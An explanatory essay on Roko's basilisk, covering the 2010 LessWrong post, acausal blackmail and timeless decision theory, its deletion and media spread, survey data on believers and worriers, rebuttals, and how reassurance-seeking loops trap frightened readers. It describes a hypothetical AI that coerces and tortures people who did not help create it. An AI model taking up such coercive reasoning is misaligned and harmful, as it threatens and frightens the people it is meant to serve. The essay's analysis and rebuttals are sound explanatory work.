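# r/RokosBasilisk and the spread of Roko's basilisk as internet folklore

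## What did Roko argue, and why was his post deleted?

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. It began in 2010 as a post on a web forum and now has its own forum on Reddit, r/RokosBasilisk.

Roko's basilisk began on LessWrong, a forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for discussion of reasoning and AI. Many of its users worried about existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or suffers a collapse it never recovers from. Some of them gave money to Yudkowsky's research charity, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. SIAI hoped that someone would build a "Friendly" AI, one that preserves human values, before anyone built a dangerous one. "Roko" was the username of a prolific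 and respected contributor. He was also an intern at SIAI the summer he wrote the post, according to *Roko's basilisk* (2021), an article in RationalWiki, whose volunteer editors write sceptically about fringe ideas and about LessWrong in particular.

### The post of 23 July 2010

Roko's basilisk post was a sequel to *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* (2010), which he had posted on 22 July to complain about how generosity harms the giver. He argued that money given to an efficient charity helps billions of strangers too slightly for them to notice, while the giver's friends, partner and children notice what they lose and retaliate. He mentioned an important figure in the existential-risk movement whose partner wanted them to put less into the movement and more into the relationship. He added that believing only you and a select few understand the danger makes you feel as if you are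 in a cult.

The next day's post offered a way out. Its title, which Wikipedia's article *Roko's basilisk* (2026) records, was "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The part that became famous takes up about a paragraph, and it assumes that the reader knows Yudkowsky's proposed goal for a Friendly AI, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). An AI with this goal would do what humanity would want if it knew and understood more. With the assumptions filled in, the argument runs like this:

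1. An AI pursuing CEV would have reason to want to exist as early as possible. Some 150,000 people die every day, and it could save many of them.
2. It would therefore have reason to want people in its past to do more about existential risk, and above all to give more money.
3. It might have committed itself in advance to punishing everyone who knew about existential risk and gave less than 100% of their disposable income.
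4. People who foresee this punishment have a reason to give now.
5. People who have never heard of existential risk, or who laugh it off, cannot respond to the threat. Punishing them would achieve nothing, so they are safe.

Roko saw that this was perverse. The future might be pleasant for people who ignored the problem and a living hell for, say, "the least generous half" of those who tried to help. Even a reader who put the chance of being punished at 1%, he wrote, should notice that it was essentially zero for someone who dismissed the whole subject. Giving more out of fear would not help much either, because it would make a donor worth threatening. Roko granted that all this would be unjust, but thought a utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on welfare, would accept this kind of injustice.

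According to RationalWiki, the AI would simulate a and punish the simulation, even if the person had died a century before the AI was built. This would frighten only someone who regards a simulated copy as himself, a view Yudkowsky had defended on LessWrong.

Retellings mostly leave out the "trick" in the post's title. Roko proposed buying a lottery ticket with a firm resolve to give all the winnings to AI research. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality, so a version of the buyer would win and donate a fortune, which would count as meeting the AI's terms. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, Roko answered "sure".

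### How a prediction stands in for a threat

Roko's argument relies on prediction to connect the future AI to the donations. An ordinary blackmailer can send a letter, but the AI cannot send anything before it exists, and once it exists, the donations are already in the past.

The idea comes from a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A being that predicts people almost perfectly sets out two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and a closed one holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one, and the being put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take only that box. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic account, only what a choice causes matters. Your choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so the theory recommends taking both. But the being has almost certainly predicted this and left the closed box empty,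 so people who follow the theory get only $1,000.

Yudkowsky's alternative was timeless decision theory (TDT), under which an agent should choose as if it were deciding what its reasoning will output wherever anyone runs or predicts that reasoning. The being in the puzzle has in effect already run your reasoning. If your reasoning leads you to take one box, the being will have predicted that, and you will find the million.

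In Roko's argument, the human is the predictor. Somebody in 2010 imagines the future AI and works out how it would treat people who did not help create it. If the forecast is accurate, the AI's policy has influenced that person's behaviour before the AI exists, without any message being sent. An AI that followed causal decision theory would see no point in punishing anybody for a past decision, so a human who knew this would have no reason to worry. An AI that reasoned along the lines of TDT might treat its own policy and the human's forecast of that policy as a single decision, and so might have a reason to adopt a policy of punishing. This is acausal blackmail, a threat that works only because the victim predicts the blackmailer. The threat does not reach people who make no forecast, which is why knowledge is supposed to be dangerous here.

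RationalWiki traces the mechanism in Roko's argument to an earlier LessWrong post, from March 2010, in which Stuart Armstrong presented acausal blackmail as an implication of TDT, as Yudkowsky had described it at an SIAI workshop. By July, people inside SIAI were discussing something like the basilisk. TDT was unfinished, though, and nobody had written a full formal version that could be used to check whether such blackmail follows. Other LessWrong users mostly rejected Roko's argument, mainly because an AI that already exists gains nothing by carrying out the punishment.

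### An argument against building the AI

In the best-known version of the story, the lesson is that people had better help create the AI. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* describes Roko as posing a dilemma in which people either help create the AI and become obsolete, or refuse and risk eternal punishment. RationalWiki's editors begin by comparing the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should worship God in case God exists, and interpret the basilisk as suggesting that people should pay for the AI's development.

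Roko concluded that if an AI pursuing CEV would torture the people who had tried hardest to bring about a good future, then CEV is a bad goal and nobody should build an AI that has it. In the comments he called for replacing CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". When another user objected that threats of torture would sooner bring SIAI an angry mob than donations, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

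In both versions, an AI of this design would punish people who held back support. People who retell the story tend to treat the AI as inevitable and conclude that you should donate, whereas Roko thought its designers still had a choice and concluded that they should choose a different design. The difference matters a good deal to how one judges LessWrong, because an attempt to frighten people into donating would be a scandal, while it is ordinary for one user of an open forum to make a bad argument against a proposed design.

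Still, the popular version has some basis in Roko's post. The lottery scheme is a plan for satisfying the AI, and Roko said he was following it. A frightened reader in July 2010 could have come away with both a reason to oppose the AI and instructions for appeasing it. RationalWiki's article does acknowledge, much further down, that Roko wanted to expose a flaw in CEV.

### The reply and the ban

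Yudkowsky replied early on 24 July. The online encyclopedia Know Your Meme reproduces his comment in its entry *Roko's Basilisk* (Caldwell, 2018). Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and told him in capital letters not to think "in sufficient detail" about superintelligences that might blackmail him, since only such thinking could give them a motive to follow through. He wrote that the right policy was to accept acausal bargains that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail, but conceded that proving this would require a more developed TDT. He said he was banning the post because it might give people horrible nightmares and might give distant superintelligences a motive to act against anyone foolish enough to think the matter through. He doubted that anyone so foolish knew enough to be at risk, and was not sure that he knew enough himself.

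According to RationalWiki, Eliezer Yudkowsky deleted the post and all the discussion beneath it within four hours. He left a notice saying the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He wrote that this would justify removing it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case", and that he would also delete further comments on the subject.

The ban lasted until October 2015. Moderators occasionally removed discussions of the basilisk, including many that argued against it. The secrecy drew far more attention than the post had. Roko deleted everything he had written on LessWrong and left. He returned briefly some months later and wrote that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas". He still put the probability of serious harm to himself at about 1 in 500.

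### What Yudkowsky believed, and who had the nightmares

Yudkowsky denied at length that he had deleted the post because he thought Roko was right, which is what many people have assumed. In a comment on r/Futurology, a subreddit about the future, on 4 August 2014, he wrote that his anger came from shock that somebody who believed he had found an idea that would make future AIs torture anyone who had it "had promptly posted it to the public Internet". This criticism of Roko applies whether or not his argument works, because it rests on what he believed. Yudkowsky added that it had always been obvious to him that no AI pursuing CEV would behave this way. But he had been thinking about all similar scenarios, and thought somebody might manage to make one of them work. Since none of them could benefit readers, he considered even a small chance of harm reason enough to keep them off the site.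 He now thought he had been foolish to yell, and wrong not to make clear that he wasn't endorsing Roko's argument.

This account comes from an interested party, four years after the event and a few weeks after unflattering press. The record from 2010 partly supports it. Even then, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone knew enough to be at risk, and he wrote that he hoped the whole thing was false. But he also warned in the same reply that Roko had potentially given superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things", and he did not distinguish there between Roko's version and a repaired one. Readers who concluded that he believed the argument were probably wrong, though the mistake was easy to make.

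Much of the later confusion comes from merging three claims: that Roko's argument is right, that some variant of it might work, and that the post distressed people. Yudkowsky rejected Roko's argument, and has written that the probability of a Friendly AI torturing people for not helping it is about zero. But he thought a variant might work, and he moderated the forum accordingly. The people who came closest to accepting the argument were Roko, with his estimate of 1 in 500, and some commenters who, according to RationalWiki, complained that reading the post had put them in greater danger. The distress is not evidence for or against the argument, since a false idea can frighten people as much as a true one.

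The report that one person at SIAI had worried to the point of "terrible nightmares" almost certainly comes from Roko's post, as RationalWiki says. In Caldwell's transcript, the sentence opens Yudkowsky's reply without quotation marks, so it reads as his own statement. The reply makes better sense if he was quoting the sentence in order to answer it. The sentence also contains the rare gender-neutral pronoun "ve", and Roko had written of "ver partner" in *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* the day before.

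If Roko wrote the line, the nightmares came before his post, so the post did not cause them. They show that the idea had badly frightened one unnamed person at SIAI. Yudkowsky claimed in the deletion notice that the post itself had harmed readers, but he did not say how many or how badly.

### The name

In European legend, a basilisk is a reptile that kills with its gaze. The more direct source of the name is "BLIT", a 1988 short story by the British science fiction writer David Langford, in which a man named Robbo paints a "basilisk" on a wall as an act of terrorism. Langford's basilisks are images that force the mind into thoughts it cannot think, and they kill whoever sees them. The LessWrong user jimrandomh remarked on the resemblance in the comments under Roko's original post.

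The comparison fits the idea of an information hazard, which is information that can harm people by being known or spread. But it is a loose one, because Langford's image kills any passer-by, while Roko's argument could threaten only someone who understood it and took it seriously. Yudkowsky used the story in 2014 to defend his instincts as a moderator, arguing that its villains are the people who paint basilisks on walls and that the decent thing to do is scrub them off.

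For some months after the deletion, LessWrong users called the post "the Forbidden Post". Another user, cousin_it, coined the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011, but it didn't start trending on Google until late 2012.

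## How did the story get from LessWrong to RationalWiki, Slate, Grimes and Musk?

While the ban lasted, anyone curious about the basilisk had to look outside LessWrong, and the obvious place was RationalWiki. Its editors kept a copy of Roko's deleted post and its comments, and wrote a long article explaining the ideas that made the post almost incomprehensible to outsiders. The anthropologist Beth Singler cites the RationalWiki copy in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018).

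### RationalWiki and its critics

RationalWiki's editors say they wrote their article on the basilisk to help frightened LessWrong readers. They had mentioned the basilisk in their entry on LessWrong, and because almost nobody else was discussing it in public, these readers began emailing them for advice. Eruditorum Press's *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a blog post whose author had recorded a podcast with David Gerard, names him as the article's primary author. Gerard has said he started it because he couldn't keep answering these readers one by one, and that he got no more such emails afterwards.

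This is plausible, since the ban had left worried readers with few places to go. But the article also makes fun of LessWrong. The editors advise readers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer", and call the affair a "spectacular failure at community management".

LessWrong users object most to the opening, which presents the basilisk as a reason to pay for AI research, though Roko meant it as a reason not to build the AI. They point out that nobody has produced an example of anyone using the argument to raise money. The press repeated the claim anyway, and Business Insider drew the moral that you had better help the robots or they would kill you. The critics call this "citogenesis", in which a claim starts on a wiki, journalists repeat it, and editors then cite the journalists as proof.

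Some of them go further and accuse Gerard of running a campaign. He has been a volunteer administrator at Wikipedia since 2004, edits RationalWiki prolifically, and openly mocks the rationalist community, the people and groups that formed around LessWrong and related blogs. His critics say he gives interviews to journalists who write about his favourite subjects, then makes sure the quotations he wants from their articles end up in Wikipedia. Most of these critics are close to the community themselves, and at least one, who has followed the quarrel for years, admits to not being neutral.

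The most important link in the chain, from RationalWiki to Slate, is hard to establish. Slate's article, which brought the story to a mass audience, neither mentioned nor linked to RationalWiki's, as Gerard himself remarked. The Slate writer may well have read it, but a deleted post about a torturing AI would have interested journalists without Gerard's help. Still, RationalWiki's article was for years the easiest explanation to find, so its emphasis had a good chance of becoming the standard one.

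### From science fiction readers to Slate

The press noticed the basilisk in July 2012, when the New York Observer put Nitasha Tiku's article about the city's futurists on its cover. Rationalists were still reluctant to talk about the basilisk aloud. Yudkowsky called the article tabloid reporting and removed the link to it from a LessWrong thread because he didn't want to improve its Google ranking.

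In February 2013 the British science fiction writer Charles Stross wrote a blog post about the basilisk. He objected that if an AI develops by improving itself over many generations, no human alive today has much to do with its existence. Punishing one of us for the delay, he wrote, would be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee what her descendants would do. Around the same time, Yudkowsky opened an uncensored discussion thread on Reddit and tried to give the basilisk an obscene name, which did not catch on.

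The story became more dramatic as people retold it. Roko had reported that one person at SIAI had nightmares. In one later version, a reader has a nervous breakdown, and LessWrong deletes the thread to protect susceptible minds.

A month before Slate covered the basilisk, it reached MetaFilter, a group blog where members post and discuss links. The thread, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), opens with RationalWiki's text about LessWrong readers in serious distress, some of whom were trying to erase evidence of themselves so that no future AI could reconstruct and torture them. The poster then warns newcomers that they may now be in danger too.

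A few MetaFilter members tried to work out the argument. One noted that an AI might just as easily punish the people who did help create it, because it would rather not exist. Another did not see why he should care what happens to a copy of himself. But the most popular early reply ignored the argument and attacked LessWrong, calling its members as rational as "Scientologists are scientific". Another member replied that this was judging a community by its worst episode. Roko had written for people who already shared his assumptions, whereas most MetaFilter readers were learning about the argument and the people who had discussed it at the same time, and were more interested in the people.

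Slate took the same angle in David Auerbach's "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", published on 17 July 2014. Caldwell's chronology of the basilisk's spread begins with this article. Auerbach explained the decision theory, but he asked in his subtitle why techno-futurists were so freaked out. He wrote that for Yudkowsky and many LessWrong users the singularity, the point at which AI outgrows human control, would create "the machine equivalent of God itself". He suggested that belief in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism", and added that the basilisk worried him less than "people who believe themselves to have transcended conventional morality".

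LessWrong users found this insulting, and they had a reasonable complaint about the evidence. Auerbach's subtitle implies that a good number of futurists believed Roko's argument, but he did not show how many did, and most of those who answered Roko in 2010 had rejected it. In Auerbach's defence, the ban had made the number hard to find out.

Yudkowsky responded within three days, in a comment on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that even if the whole idea were correct in outline, you would need to know more technical detail about the evil AI than anyone on Earth did, just as you would need to know a good deal about Cthulhu before Cthulhu tried to eat your soul. He also removed a number of people from LessWrong's Facebook group without warning, including some who had joined threads about the Slate article. He later said he had been removing everyone who made stupid comments,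 and that people mocking the basilisk were only some of them.

The title of Auerbach's Slate article, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", has lasted better than anything else in it. In December 2015, a YouTube channel called Countdown Central included the basilisk in a video of the "10 Scariest Theories Known to Man". By 2018, Vice was presenting Slate's headline as a common opinion, writing that people often cite the basilisk as the most terrifying thought experiment of all time.

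### The xkcd comic

On 21 November 2014 the popular webcomic xkcd published a strip about the AI-box experiment, a game in which one player pretends to be a captive AI and tries to talk the other into releasing it. In the strip, the AI would rather stay in its box. Roko's basilisk appears only as an object of ridicule in the text shown when a reader hovers over the picture.

In the LessWrong thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment* (2014), users braced for visitors. One noticed that RationalWiki's article was at the top of Google's results and suggested that LessWrong should have a page stating what its users thought. Yudkowsky's explanation was hard to find among Reddit comments. Another user complained that thousands of people would now first hear of the AI-box experiment alongside a much less important idea that they were supposed to laugh at.

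Yudkowsky posted a comment of about twelve paragraphs to the xkcd subreddit, attacking RationalWiki. The moderators deleted it, pointing out that the comic had not mentioned RationalWiki and telling him to keep his "personal vendetta" out of their forum. They later restored an edited version.

On LessWrong, one user argued that Yudkowsky had no right to complain about people learning of the basilisk from RationalWiki, since he had prevented them from learning about it on LessWrong. Someone else replied that you can help cause something and still have grounds to object to it. Both points seem right. If RationalWiki's editors got Roko's argument wrong, that is their fault, but Yudkowsky's ban had left readers without a competing account. LessWrong's wiki didn't get its own page on the basilisk until the ban ended in October 2015, almost a year after the comic.

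### Did the ban make the basilisk famous?

Nearly everyone who tells this story, including RationalWiki's editors, attributes the basilisk's fame to the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress something draws attention to it. The effect is named after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit to get a photograph of her house taken off the internet made the photograph famous.

The deletion alone does not neatly explain the basilisk's spread, because interest outside LessWrong came late. Yudkowsky deleted the post in July 2010, and LessWrong users reacted quickly. That December, one user threatened to email right-wing bloggers each time a moderator censored a post, hoping to provoke harmful regulation and so make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely. Outside LessWrong, the basilisk got little attention at first. It did not have its name until February 2011, searches for the name rose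 only in late 2012, and the mass press began covering it in 2014.

The delay does not refute the Streisand explanation, because the ban was still in force in 2014 and still peculiar enough for a journalist to report as news. RationalWiki's editors call the basilisk "a reliable space-filler for journalists" covering LessWrong for other reasons. The search figures are also a poor guide to the first months, since nobody could search for a name that did not exist yet. But the delay does count against the simplest version of the story, in which deleting a post is enough to make it famous. The post first needed a memorable name, an explanation that outsiders could follow, and attention from people with large audiences.

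Comparing Roko's post with others on LessWrong gives a better argument for the Streisand effect. According to RationalWiki's editors, users often posted silly extrapolations of local ideas, and readers voted nearly all of them down and forgot them. People remember Roko's, which Yudkowsky shouted about and banned. But Roko's was also the one in which a benevolent machine tortures its supporters, which would have been a good story even without the ban. We also can't say how often suppression backfires, because nobody hears about the deletions that work.

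The ban was probably necessary for the basilisk's fame, but not sufficient. It gave journalists a scandal to report and left RationalWiki as the main place to read about the basilisk. Yudkowsky has since called removing the post "a huge mistake".

### Grimes, Musk and a pun

The basilisk entered pop music the same month the ban ended. On 26 October 2015, the Canadian musician Grimes released a video for her song "Flesh Without Blood". One of the video's four characters is "Rococo Basilisk" (some sources spell it "Roccoco"), named after the ornate style of eighteenth-century France. Grimes told the music site Fuse that the character is "doomed to be eternally tortured by an artificial intelligence" but is also a bit like Marie Antoinette, a description that leaves out the reason for the torture.

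Television followed in April 2018, with an episode of the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley*. The programmer Gilfoyle decides to work on a new AI because, if all-powerful machines are inevitable, they "will punish those of us who did not help them get there". Gilfoyle's "inevitable" is exactly what Roko did not assume. (*Black Mirror*, the British anthology series about technology, also referred to the basilisk, in its 2025 episode "Plaything".)

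A few weeks later, on 7 May 2018, the gossip column Page Six reported that Grimes was dating Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and would appear with him that evening at the Met Gala, a fashion event in New York. According to the report, which Fox News also carried, the two had met online about a month earlier through a joke that Musk had planned to tweet. Stereogum quoted Page Six's "insider" as saying that Musk was researching a "Rococo Basilisk" joke when he saw that Grimes had already made it, and contacted her. Grimes reportedly said that nobody had understood the joke in three years. Musk tweeted "Rococo basilisk" on the day of the report.

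The evidence for all this was thin. Robinson noted in *Elon Musk may be dating pop musician Grimes* that Page Six had relied on an unnamed source and that the couple had not publicly confirmed the relationship. Their appearance together at the gala shows that they were a couple, but not how they met. Musk's tweet is also weak evidence because, as Complex suggested at the time, he may have posted it in response to the report.

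The story kept spreading anyway. Hughes's *Grimes Is Apparently Dating Elon Musk* (2018) brought it to Canadian music fans the same day, and *This Horrifying AI Thought Experiment Got Elon Musk a Date* (2018) brought it to Space.com's readers. These readers wanted news about the couple, so journalists had to explain the basilisk to people with no interest in decision theory. The Conversation used the romance to introduce Newcomb's problem and Pascal's wager.

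Vice published its explanation on 8 May. In its version, an AI that pursues human good can never finish, because things could always be better. It might therefore kill everyone who did not help create it, for impeding progress. This is easier to follow than Roko's version, but it is a different argument. The AI would kill people because they were in its way, which does not involve acausal blackmail. Vice nevertheless kept the blackmail argument's warning that readers were now implicated.

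The story of how Grimes and Musk got together also changed. In reports from May 2018, Grimes made the joke in a music video, Musk found it while looking up his own version, and he tweeted the pun only about a month after they met. By November 2018, the Scottish newspaper The Herald was reporting that Grimes had revealed the joke on Twitter. The Herald also warned that people who learn of the basilisk often wish they hadn't, which sounds like Roko's own regret extended to all readers. When the couple later separated, Vice reported that Musk had tweeted the pun and then realised that Grimes had tweeted the same joke three years earlier.

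Vice's own explainer had given the events in their original order. The later version leaves out the video and moves Musk's tweet from the end of the story to the beginning. A writer working from memory could easily make these changes without inventing anything, because two people tweeting the same joke is a simpler story than the original.

Grimes returned to the subject on 28 November 2018 with "We Appreciate Power", whose singers side with the AI and expect that "AI will reward us when it reigns". Roko's post included no such reward. According to the press release, simply by hearing the song, listeners would show their support to future AI overlords, who would then be "less likely to delete your offspring". This reversed the 2010 idea that hearing about the AI put people in danger. The video had more than 400,000 views within 48 hours, and on 30 November Caldwell added Roko's basilisk to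 Know Your Meme.

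## What happens on r/RokosBasilisk, and does reassurance help frightened readers?

Hardly anyone outside Reddit has written about r/RokosBasilisk, so this account, which draws on published work rather than the forum itself, can only be a sketch. The best evidence is in the bibliography of Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, which cites two threads from the forum. A user called ConcernedSitizen posted "Slaying the Basilisk with Sitizens Mirror" on 19 August 2015, and another user posted "The Flaw of Roko's Basilisk: Empathy and a Complete Perspective" on 13 October. Judging by the titles, both were trying to defeat the idea. The mirror probably refers to the legend that a basilisk dies if it sees its own reflection.

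The August thread shows that people were using the subreddit while LessWrong still banned the subject.

Two titles can't show what the subreddit is usually like, especially since Singler was writing about religion and had little reason to cite jokes. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many posts are jokes, rebuttals or pleas for help, so calling the forum mostly frightened or mostly playful would be a guess. The evidence about frightened readers is much better on LessWrong, where they still turn up.

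### Frightened readers on LessWrong

One LessWrong user, who seldom posted there, created a second account for fear of ridicule and wrote that dread of the basilisk made sleep impossible some nights. The user asked how other people had stopped "spiraling" and whether recent progress in AI had made the scenario more plausible, but did not want another debate about whether the argument works.

The user had also thought of several new worries. One was that we might be living in a simulation that the AI is already running as a test. Another was that the AI might punish people who give in to blackmail and spare those who refuse. The user also wondered what ordinary people should do if they have no way of helping to build an AI.

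Most of the replies were arguments anyway. One person said they had never spiralled because counterarguments came to them easily, and hoped that someone who had reasoned their way into the fear could reason their way out. Another thought that whether an idea makes sense is separate from how you respond to it. This user wrote that some people feel they can't be at peace until they have answered every possible objection, but that it is also possible not to care.

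A separate LessWrong post teaches readers to handle the fear without addressing the argument. It suggests that they learn to name the emotion, then set aside half an hour in a quiet place and let themselves feel the fear until it settles. This advice is sensible enough, but the post ends by saying that if the basilisk might be a real threat, people need to be calm enough to work on it. A frightened reader could easily take that as confirmation that the threat is real.

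A LessWrong moderator wrote in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) that a new user with fears of this kind appeared about once a month, which is a small number for a well-known website.

### How many people believed it, and how many worried?

In 2016, LessWrong users surveyed the forum's readers and people who had moved on to related blogs. About 2,000 people answered the first question about the basilisk, and 73% knew what it was. Of those who said where they had read the argument, 20% named Roko's post, 20% RationalWiki and 11% Reddit. The Reddit figure covers the whole site, not only r/RokosBasilisk.

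Of those who answered, 75 people, or 5%, said Roko's argument was correct. Another 23% thought it correct but said its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 72% rejected it. The 5% may be too high, because pollsters find that a few percent of people will agree to almost anything, and eight of the 75 had also said they didn't know what the basilisk was. Some believers may have hidden their views to avoid embarrassment, though.

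More people had worried than believed. About 21% said they had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, and more than half of these added that they worry about everything. The organisers also asked for the longest time anyone had spent worrying:

| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47% |
| A few seconds or a minute | 535 | 35% |
| An hour | 176 | 12% |
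| One to three days | 68 | 4% |
| A week or more | 25 | 2% |

Among the 804 people who worried, 88% did so for no more than an hour. The published analysis puts the share at 94%, but that figure mistakenly includes everyone who never worried. Its broad conclusion, that most people who worried got over it quickly, still holds. But five people chose "over a year" or "years", and 89 said they were worrying at the time of the survey. Two-thirds of those 89 again said that they worry about everything.

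The survey is also relevant to Auerbach's "referendum on autism" remark in Slate. Respondents with autism were somewhat more likely to have felt anxious about the basilisk, while those with anxiety disorders, especially obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), were much more likely to have felt anxious.

There is little evidence that fear of the basilisk was raising money. People who accepted the argument were about twice as likely as others to donate to Yudkowsky's research institute, but together they gave only about $6,600. This was roughly 5% of the total, and they made up about the same share of respondents. Among people who had worried about the basilisk, the most common donation was $10, while Roko's AI demanded all of a person's disposable income. People who worry about the basilisk probably worry about AI in general, and would have been more likely to donate anyway.

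All these figures come from volunteers who could have lied and who knew far more about the basilisk than the public does, so the figures are not reliable evidence about the users of r/RokosBasilisk.

### Do the rebuttals work?

The most common objection to Roko's argument is still that the punishment comes too late to benefit the AI. In his 2014 Reddit comment, which the moderator reproduces in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle.

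He did not think it was decisive, because some theories of rational choice allow an agent to keep a commitment that has stopped being useful. The prisoner's dilemma gives a good reason to allow this. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Many philosophers would like a theory under which rational players can cooperate even if they play only once. But an agent that can keep a promise when breaking it would be better for the agent might also be able to carry out a threat under the same conditions.

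Yudkowsky's better objection is that the AI could bluff. The AI does best if you believe in the punishment and donate, and it then punishes no one. It has a reason to carry out the threat only if you could have told a sincere AI from a bluffing one. That would take very detailed knowledge of how the AI reasons, and vaguely imagining a future AI is not enough. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth knew enough to get blackmailed even on purpose. The moderator would want "at least a planet-sized brain" before trying.

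This objection relies on human limits, so it does not cover every case. One commenter accepted it for humans but still worried about what happens after AI exists, when the parties to such threats may understand each other much better. That may be a real problem for people who design AIs, but it gives nobody a reason to fear punishment for failing to donate today.

Refusing to give in also removes the motive for the threat. Suppose, purely for illustration, that earlier creation is worth 10 to the AI, that punishing one person costs it 1, and that it can tell how each person would respond. Its gains and losses are then:

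| | Person who would give in | Person who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| AI commits to punishing | +10 | −1 |
| AI makes no threat | 0 | 0 |

If the person would give in, the AI gains 10 and never has to punish them. If the person would refuse, the AI gets no help and loses 1 by punishing them, so it does better to leave them alone. The threat therefore benefits the AI only against people who would give in. Governments that refuse to pay ransoms reason in much the same way, and so did Yudkowsky when he told Roko in 2010 to ignore all acausal blackmail.

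An AI that could simulate people well enough to punish them, as the scenario requires, should also be able to work out who would have refused. If it couldn't tell people apart, someone who refuses might suffer because of those who would give in. With these numbers, the AI would gain from threatening everybody if more than one person in eleven would give in. But there is much less to fear from an AI that can't simulate people that well.

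Refusing takes no courage, though a frightened person may feel too weak to do it. Someone who is terrified but does nothing for the AI still counts as refusing in the table, because the AI got no help. The sleepless LessWrong user's question about ordinary people has a similar answer. If you can't make the AI arrive sooner, the 10 in the table shrinks to almost nothing, and there is no point in threatening you, whether or not you would give in.

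This argument shows that the scenario gives no good reason to obey, since obedience is what would make the threat worthwhile. It is about a very simple game, and it doesn't rule out that some possible mind would punish people.

Another popular rebuttal is that different AIs could make opposite demands. Suppose, again for illustration, that one possible AI would punish everyone who did not help create it, and that a rival would punish everyone who did. Each has a 1% chance of existing, and either punishment amounts to a loss of 1,000. If you help the first AI, you risk punishment by the rival, for an expected loss of 10 (1% of 1,000). If you don't help, you risk punishment by the first AI, and your expected loss is also 10. Since the expected losses are equal and helping costs money, you are better off not helping.

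The obvious reply is that the two AIs need not be equally likely. If the first has a 2% chance of existing and the rival still has a 1% chance, the expected loss is 20 for refusing to help and 10 for helping. Helping then looks worthwhile if the effort it takes amounts to a loss of less than 10. And if the punishment is eternal torture rather than a loss of 1,000, even a tiny difference in the chances could outweigh everything else in a person's life.

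Defenders of the rebuttal can answer that nobody knows which way the difference goes. To justify 2% rather than 1%, you would need evidence about which AIs people will build and what each would demand, and a vivid story about one of them is not evidence. The possible AIs might even bargain over whom to punish, as one LessWrong user suggested, and no human could work out the terms.

That is a good reason not to obey any AI in particular. But not knowing which of two chances is larger doesn't make them equal, and a person who multiplies tiny chances by enormous stakes may feel obliged to keep trying to work out which is larger. The sleepless user had already thought of an AI with the opposite demand, which brought "existential paralysis" rather than relief. The arguments from bluffing and refusal are better because they work even if the chances don't cancel.

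### Why a sound answer may not calm someone

In the moderator's experience, frightened users respond to each explanation by asking about an edge case it did not cover, and "no amount of explanation is really satisfying". The moderator guesses that many are caught in an anxiety loop, and that thinking more about the basilisk keeps it going.

Research on OCD describes a similar loop. People with OCD have recurrent, unwanted and distressing thoughts (obsessions) and try to relieve the distress with repeated acts such as washing or checking (compulsions). Asking for reassurance can also be a compulsion. The answer brings relief, but the doubt comes back and the person asks again. Each time, the relief strengthens the urge to ask.

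No one has studied fear of the basilisk in this way, and being frightened by it does not mean someone has OCD. The research is useful as an analogy because it explains how a correct answer can fail to help.

A support forum can keep people seeking reassurance even when everyone on it is kind. In *Analyzing the Contents of a Large, Public Online Peer Support Forum* (2025), Sun, Pittenger and Ching examined one day's activity on r/OCD in August 2023, which consisted of 132 new posts with 739 comments. By far the most common activity, found in 512 posts and comments, was connecting with people who had similar symptoms. Many users described a fear and asked whether anyone else had it, and others usually replied that they did.

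Sun and colleagues thought the forum offered real support and useful information about treatment, but suggested that health professionals moderate such forums closely and that users share less detail about their symptoms. They could not tell from a single post whether its author wanted company, reassurance or both. The same difficulty would arise on r/RokosBasilisk, where a post titled "Is there a flaw in this argument?" might come from a curious philosophy student or from someone who has asked the same thing every night for a month.

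AI already features in some people's obsessions. In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analysed 100 Reddit posts about AI from a forum for people with OCD. Of the 35 posts that described obsessions involving AI, 16 described existential ones, such as a fear that AI would destroy the world or replicate everything that makes people human. The sample was not random and Barkhuff categorised the posts alone, so these numbers are weak evidence of how common such fears are.

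Another 31 of the posts described using AI for compulsions, often by asking a chatbot for reassurance. One person's friends seemed to think the person was getting better because the questions had stopped, but the person was now asking ChatGPT instead. People on a forum eventually get tired of answering, while a chatbot will usually produce another rebuttal of the basilisk for as long as someone keeps asking.

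The basilisk seems well suited to this kind of loop. The punishment is as bad as anyone can imagine, no experiment can rule it out, and new versions keep appearing. In *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, a science blogger at Last Word on Nothing assures readers that the idea "is stupid" and that it is safe to read on, but also mentions versions in which the AI travels through time to abduct its victims. A reader who has accepted a rebuttal of Roko's version can start worrying again about the next one.

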